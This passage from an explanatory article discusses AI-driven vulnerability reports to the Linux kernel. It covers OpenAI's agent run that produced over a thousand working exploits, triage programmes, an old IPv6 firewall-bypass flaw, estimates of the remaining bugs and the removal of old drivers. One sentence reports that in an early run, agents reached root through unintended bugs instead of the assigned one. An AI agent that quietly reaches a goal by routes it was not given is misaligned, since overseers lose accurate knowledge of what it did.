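Even an exact count of reports would be hard to interpret, because more people were searching with better tools. Suppose the list received 50 reports a week in April, and the new rules keep 40 percent of reports away from it. If the number of people searching then doubled, the list would receive 100 reports a week without the rules and 60 with them, so the team would see more email than in April even though the rules were working well.

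OpenAI's October run shows how quickly the tools have improved. Its agents chose about 7 percent of the kernel's code to examine, because ordinary users can reach it and it matters for security. Within 12 hours they had found 2,308 possible bugs, and after another 30 hours of testing they had reproduced 1,724 of them. They then wrote 1,169 working exploits, which used 948 distinct flaws by OpenAI's count.

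About a quarter of the possible bugs could not be reproduced, close to the share of false findings Kroah-Hartman described in August. The agents filtered these out before involving a human, which most reporters' tools in spring probably could not do. OpenAI's researchers still had to check the results. In an early run, 20 of 200 successful exploits reached root through an unknown bug other than the one the agent was supposed to use.

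The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw, so few hobbyists will repeat it on that scale. Cheaper tools also add to the number of reports. According to TechSpot, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped people find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including the kernel.

Better tools can also spare the developers some bad reports. In June OpenAI described a programme in which engineers from Trail of Bits, a security company, check AI findings before sending them to a project. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the engineers reproduce each bug, compare it with the project's threat model, remove duplicates and write patches. If kernel reports improve, programmes like this may deserve some credit, though OpenAI has an interest in presenting its programme favourably.

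If developers work through the old bugs, reports will eventually fall even if nobody follows the rules. Old bugs were still turning up in December. The Hacker News' *Critical 21-Year-Old Linux Kernel Flaw Lets Attackers Bypass Firewalls* (2026) describes one that had been in the kernel since about 2005 and lets remote attackers get past firewall rules by sending specially made IPv6 packet fragments.

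Researchers could estimate how many old bugs are left by comparing separate searches. Suppose one group finds 900 bugs, another independently finds 300, and 30 are on both lists. The first group has found a tenth of the second group's bugs, so it has probably found about a tenth of all the bugs such searches can find, which puts the total at roughly 9,000. If both groups use similar models, they will tend to find the same bugs, and the true total will be higher than the estimate. Companies would have to share their lists with someone they trust, since the lists are dangerous until the bugs are fixed.

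**Removing old code** also reduces the number of reports, and saves more work than any reporting rule because nobody has to triage, fix or test the code again. TechSpot reports that earlier in 2026 maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers and the whole ISDN subsystem, which supported a now little-used way of sending data over telephone lines. Together these had contained dozens of CVEs. Kroah-Hartman also removed vme_user, a driver that gives programs access to VME, an old standard for connecting the parts of industrial computers. Rudra describes the removal as Kroah-Hartman's response to reports of bugs that people had found with language models.

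Removing abandoned drivers probably has a small direct effect, since a few dozen CVEs are only a few percent of the more than 1,500 in version 7.2. But AI tools can examine an abandoned driver as easily as a popular one, and there may be nobody who knows how to fix the abandoned one. Once a driver is removed, the few people who still own the hardware must stay on an older kernel or maintain the driver themselves.
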